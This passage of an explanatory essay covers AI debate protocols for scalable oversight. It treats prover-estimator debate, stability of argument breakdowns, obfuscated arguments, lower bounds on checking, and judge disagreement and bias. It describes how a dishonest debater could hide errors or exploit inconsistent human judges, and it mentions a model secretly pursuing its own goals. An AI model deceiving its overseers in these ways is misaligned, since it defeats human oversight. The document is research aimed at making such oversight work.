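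The paper proves that Alice can earn an average score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if she answers honestly and her argument meets certain conditions. Here *d* is the number of levels at which she splits a claim, and ρ measures how fragile her breakdowns are. The paper also proves that if she is sometimes wrong, Bob can limit her average score to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a margin that he can shrink by computing more. So when Bob can adapt to every change in Alice's strategy, she does best by answering nearly all questions correctly.

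These results hold on average over many questions, so a particular wrong answer may still do well. They also show that a good strategy for Bob exists, but not that training will find it. The proof constructs the strategy by repeatedly correcting any estimates that Alice could exploit, and each correction uses the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. The proof's upper limit on Bob's computation also includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for *q* subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about 134 million for nine.

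Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol to other researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a reader asked what would happen if Alice knew where the error was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that Alice and Bob are supposed to be the same model or similar ones, and that the protection fails if Alice is much stronger.

Guan and Hou tried to train two models this way, using models with up to eight billion parameters, but did not succeed. In a sample debate, the estimator gave probabilities near 50 per cent at every level, even though it was given the story. We can learn little about obfuscation from this result, because they kept the trees shallow and didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden errors.

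### When a breakdown is stable

The main condition for an honest prover is stability. Suppose somebody has at most a probability ε of being wrong about each subclaim, and the errors can occur together in any pattern. A breakdown is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such pattern,

chance of a wrong answer to the main claim ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose everybody agrees to close the bridge to lorries if most of nine ultrasound readings show deep cracks, and all nine do. Alice can list all nine readings as subclaims, so that the conclusion holds if at least five are correct. Or she can list only five, which is still a majority, and claim that all five are correct.

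| Breakdown | Errors it takes to change the answer | ρ | Highest chance of a wrong answer if each subclaim has a 4% chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine readings, of which at least five must be correct | 5 | 9/5 = 1.8 | 7.2% |
| Five readings, all of which must be correct | 1 | 5 | 20% |

The last column assumes the worst pattern of errors. In the worst case for the nine readings, errors always come in groups of exactly five. In the worst case for the five readings, no two errors ever occur together, so each one spoils the conclusion separately. If the protocol allows a ρ of up to 2, the first breakdown is stable enough and the second isn't, although both give the same conclusion from the same set of readings.

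The difference affects how easily Bob can deny something true. Suppose he insists that most of the readings do not show deep cracks. If Alice lists five readings, he can say that one is wrong but he can't tell which. Each reading then has a probability of 80 per cent, so Alice can gain only 0.2 points (before any multiplier) by picking one and showing it is correct. If she lists all nine, Bob has to say that at least five are wrong. At least one reading must then have a probability of 44 per cent or less, and Alice can gain at least 0.56 points by picking it.

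In both cases, Alice's gain is 1/ρ. It shrinks at each further level, so the number of debates needed to reveal a false denial grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. With three levels, that is about 6 debates when ρ is 1.8 and 125 when ρ is 5.

The definition above corrects an earlier version of the paper, which defined stability through conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the others). This made its main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun, three of the current authors, found and fixed the error.

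### Safe, but not always useful

The protocol is safe without stability in the sense that it still limits a dishonest Alice's score. However she breaks up her claims, Bob has a strategy that stops her from gaining, on average, from wrong answers.

The protocol is useful only if an honest Alice can find a stable breakdown and answer every subclaim in it correctly. If all the breakdowns she can find are unstable, the protocol rejects her correct argument along with the false ones. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe such a question as getting no answer, and point out that a protocol that often gives no answer isn't much use. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.)

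Arguments that rest on many separate pieces of evidence are the most likely to be stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving write in their post that an argument has a stable version whenever enough independent evidence supports its smallest claims. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, so the paper suggests that debaters write the mathematical parts in a language that software can check and debate only the rest.

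In comments on the post, Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't change anyone's view much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and called the paper's title a bit misleading. She later said she didn't think the protocol solves the examples she had started with, in which the honest arguments were also long and relied on nearly every step. A protocol that rejects all such arguments to keep out the false ones also rejects the true ones.

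Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case, suggested that the new result should still matter to people who had thought of obfuscation as a threat to safety. Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a problem of telling honest arguments from dishonest ones, since anyone can be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

The post acknowledges that the result doesn't show whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment and said that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. He wanted more debates with human participants and test questions designed to reveal obfuscation.

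Barnes sees two ways the problem might be manageable. Obfuscation might be rare, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. She noted that her own debaters might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, a new protocol might recognise when debaters understand an argument well enough that they would know which branch contained an error if there were one. Mathematicians understand the proof that a primality test works this well, because they can quickly tell whether a proposed step is right, but nobody can tell which range of numbers contains a factor of RSA-2048.

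### A guarantee for every question

The later protocol by Li and colleagues covers the same kind of problem as prover-estimator debate. It still requires stability, and Bob can reject a breakdown that is too sensitive to errors, but he no longer gives probabilities. If he accepts a breakdown, he picks a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on how much the conclusion relies on each one.

To find the odds, Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors that would change the answer has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the fractional block sensitivity, which equals ρ in the definition of stability. Suppose the agreed rule is that the beams are dangerous if an engineer's calculation and at least two of three crack readings are right. Alice says that all four subclaims are true.

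- An error in the calculation would change the answer by itself, so the calculation gets a weight of 1.
- It takes errors in two readings to change the answer, so each reading gets a weight of 1/2.
- The total weight is 2.5, so Bob picks the calculation 40 per cent of the time and each reading 20 per cent of the time.

If Alice's conclusion is false, either the calculation is wrong or at least two readings are. In both cases, Bob has at least a 40 per cent chance of picking a false subclaim. He doesn't need an opinion about which subclaims are false, so Alice gains nothing by hiding the error from him.

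| | Original recursive debate | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the next subclaim | Bob | Alice | Bob, at random with calculated odds |
| What Bob has to work out | Which subclaim is false | How likely each subclaim is | How the conclusion depends on the subclaims |
| Where the guarantee holds | Every question, if the debaters have unlimited computing power | On average over many questions | Every question |

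The new protocol's guarantee holds for each question separately. If Alice gives a wrong answer, she has at least a 1 in ρᵈ chance of losing each debate, whatever she does. If she can find a tree of stable breakdowns and answer everything in it correctly, she always wins. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both debaters, which means it works whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so training has to let him catch up each time she changes. Li and colleagues expect training to be easier when honesty is dominant.

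They prove that no protocol can do substantially better. If every breakdown in a tree with d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker who wants to be right with probability 1 − δ needs at least (1 − 2δ) × ρᵈ judgements, even if the checker sees the whole tree and has an honest Bob to help. With a ρ of 4, three levels and a δ of 5 per cent, that is 58 judgements. The protocol itself needs about 190, so no other method could need much less than a third as many. The result is called instance-optimal because the limit applies to each tree, not just to the hardest ones.

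The argument for the limit resembles the RSA example. If a checker asks for only a few judgements, it must rarely look at some set of final claims that could change the answer. If the errors are there, the checker will probably miss them. The proof assumes that the final claims are all different and that the checker can learn how people judge them only by asking. It doesn't cover debaters who could recognise a flawed branch without asking a judge, so Barnes's second hope remains possible.

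The new protocol doesn't solve the original examples either. If Alice claims that none of ten ranges contains a factor of RSA-2048, ρ is 10, so with a limit of 4 she rightly loses at once. But an honest proof that relies on ten steps also has a ρ of 10, so anyone who offers it loses too. Li and colleagues consider it natural to distrust arguments that rest on imprecise human judgement and fail if a single piece of evidence is wrong. That is reasonable for crack readings and policy questions, but less so for a proof whose steps people can check with near certainty.

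### When competent judges disagree

Both protocols assume that the final claim has one correct answer and that a human judge will give it. This is plausible when the judge only has to look up a date in the repair log. But competent people could disagree about whether closing the bridge would delay lorry drivers too much.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues raise this objection to debate and related methods in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about AI systems that do safety research on later AI systems. Experts may disagree about a subclaim, such as how relevant a particular experiment is to whether a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Breaking up a question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say it is an open question how often this is true in safety research.

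One response is to ask more judges. Irving, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), treats human judgement as a probability distribution over answers. Asking enough times reduces the effect of random variation, but doesn't address errors that judges share. Buhl and colleagues similarly expect random errors to cancel out during training, but worry about systematic ones, such as those caused by shared biases.

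Competent judges may disagree without making either kind of error. Suppose 60 per cent of them think that a ten-minute delay is acceptable. A debater who defends this view wins 60 per cent of the time if one randomly chosen judge decides, and about 98 per cent of the time if 101 judges decide by majority vote. The majority verdict is much more predictable, but it does not show that two judges in five disagree. A panel with more hauliers might just as predictably give the opposite verdict.

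Majority voting can hide legitimate differences between judges, just as it could between analysts drawing argument graphs. One alternative is to ask what share of judges hold a view, as in the protocol that asked how many people would find a flaw in a study of caffeine. "Sixty per cent of these judges find the delay acceptable" can be correct even if no single judge's view is. But somebody still has to decide whether 60 per cent is enough to justify closing the bridge.

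A stable breakdown gives some protection because it makes the choice of judge matter less. Suppose a randomly chosen judge has at most a 10 per cent chance of disagreeing with a reference judge about any one subclaim. By the definition of stability, their overall conclusions then differ at most 18 per cent of the time if Alice lists all nine readings, but could differ 50 per cent of the time if she lists five. However, the bound weakens with each level, and after three levels with a ρ of 1.8 it rises to 58 per cent, which is too high to be much use.

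A second objection from Bowkis and colleagues concerns evidence that can fail all at once. They imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new model is safe but all rely on the same unproven theory of how models behave. To use invented numbers, suppose each paper has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong would be one in ten billion if their errors were independent, but 10 per cent if every error came from the shared theory.

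The definition of stability already covers shared errors, because it allows any pattern of errors. The current version of prover-estimator debate also has Bob estimate how likely subclaims are to be false together. But he can only do this if he knows that the papers share an assumption, and a human judge may not know it either. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge with three pieces of evidence could tell if the pieces were independent. The debaters also need a rule for deciding what the ten papers establish, and competent people may disagree about that rule before they judge any subclaims.

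Inconsistent judges give Alice a further advantage because she chooses the subclaims. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people tended to find claims with a positive tone more probable. Bob could try to predict their verdicts, but those verdicts might be inconsistent. Alice could then choose a breakdown that forced him to contradict either the judge or himself. Irving called this a big issue. Debate is supposed to reach the same result as judging every branch, with less work, so if people's biases would make that result wrong, debate can't be relied on to correct it.

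Buhl and colleagues make the quality of human judgement an explicit assumption of their safety case. In training, a model would imitate the human judges, so there are two gaps to limit, one between the model and the judges and one between the judges and the truth. Trial debates on questions with known answers could help measure the second gap. But people may make different mistakes on questions nobody can check, and it is unclear how small the gap has to be.

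They also exclude questions that involve value judgements, and suggest letting debaters block subclaims that people are likely to get systematically wrong. In the bridge debate, excluding value judgements would remove B's subclaim that closing the bridge wouldn't delay lorry drivers too much. The judge could still settle whether the beams may fail, but the council would have to weigh that danger against the delay without help from the debate.
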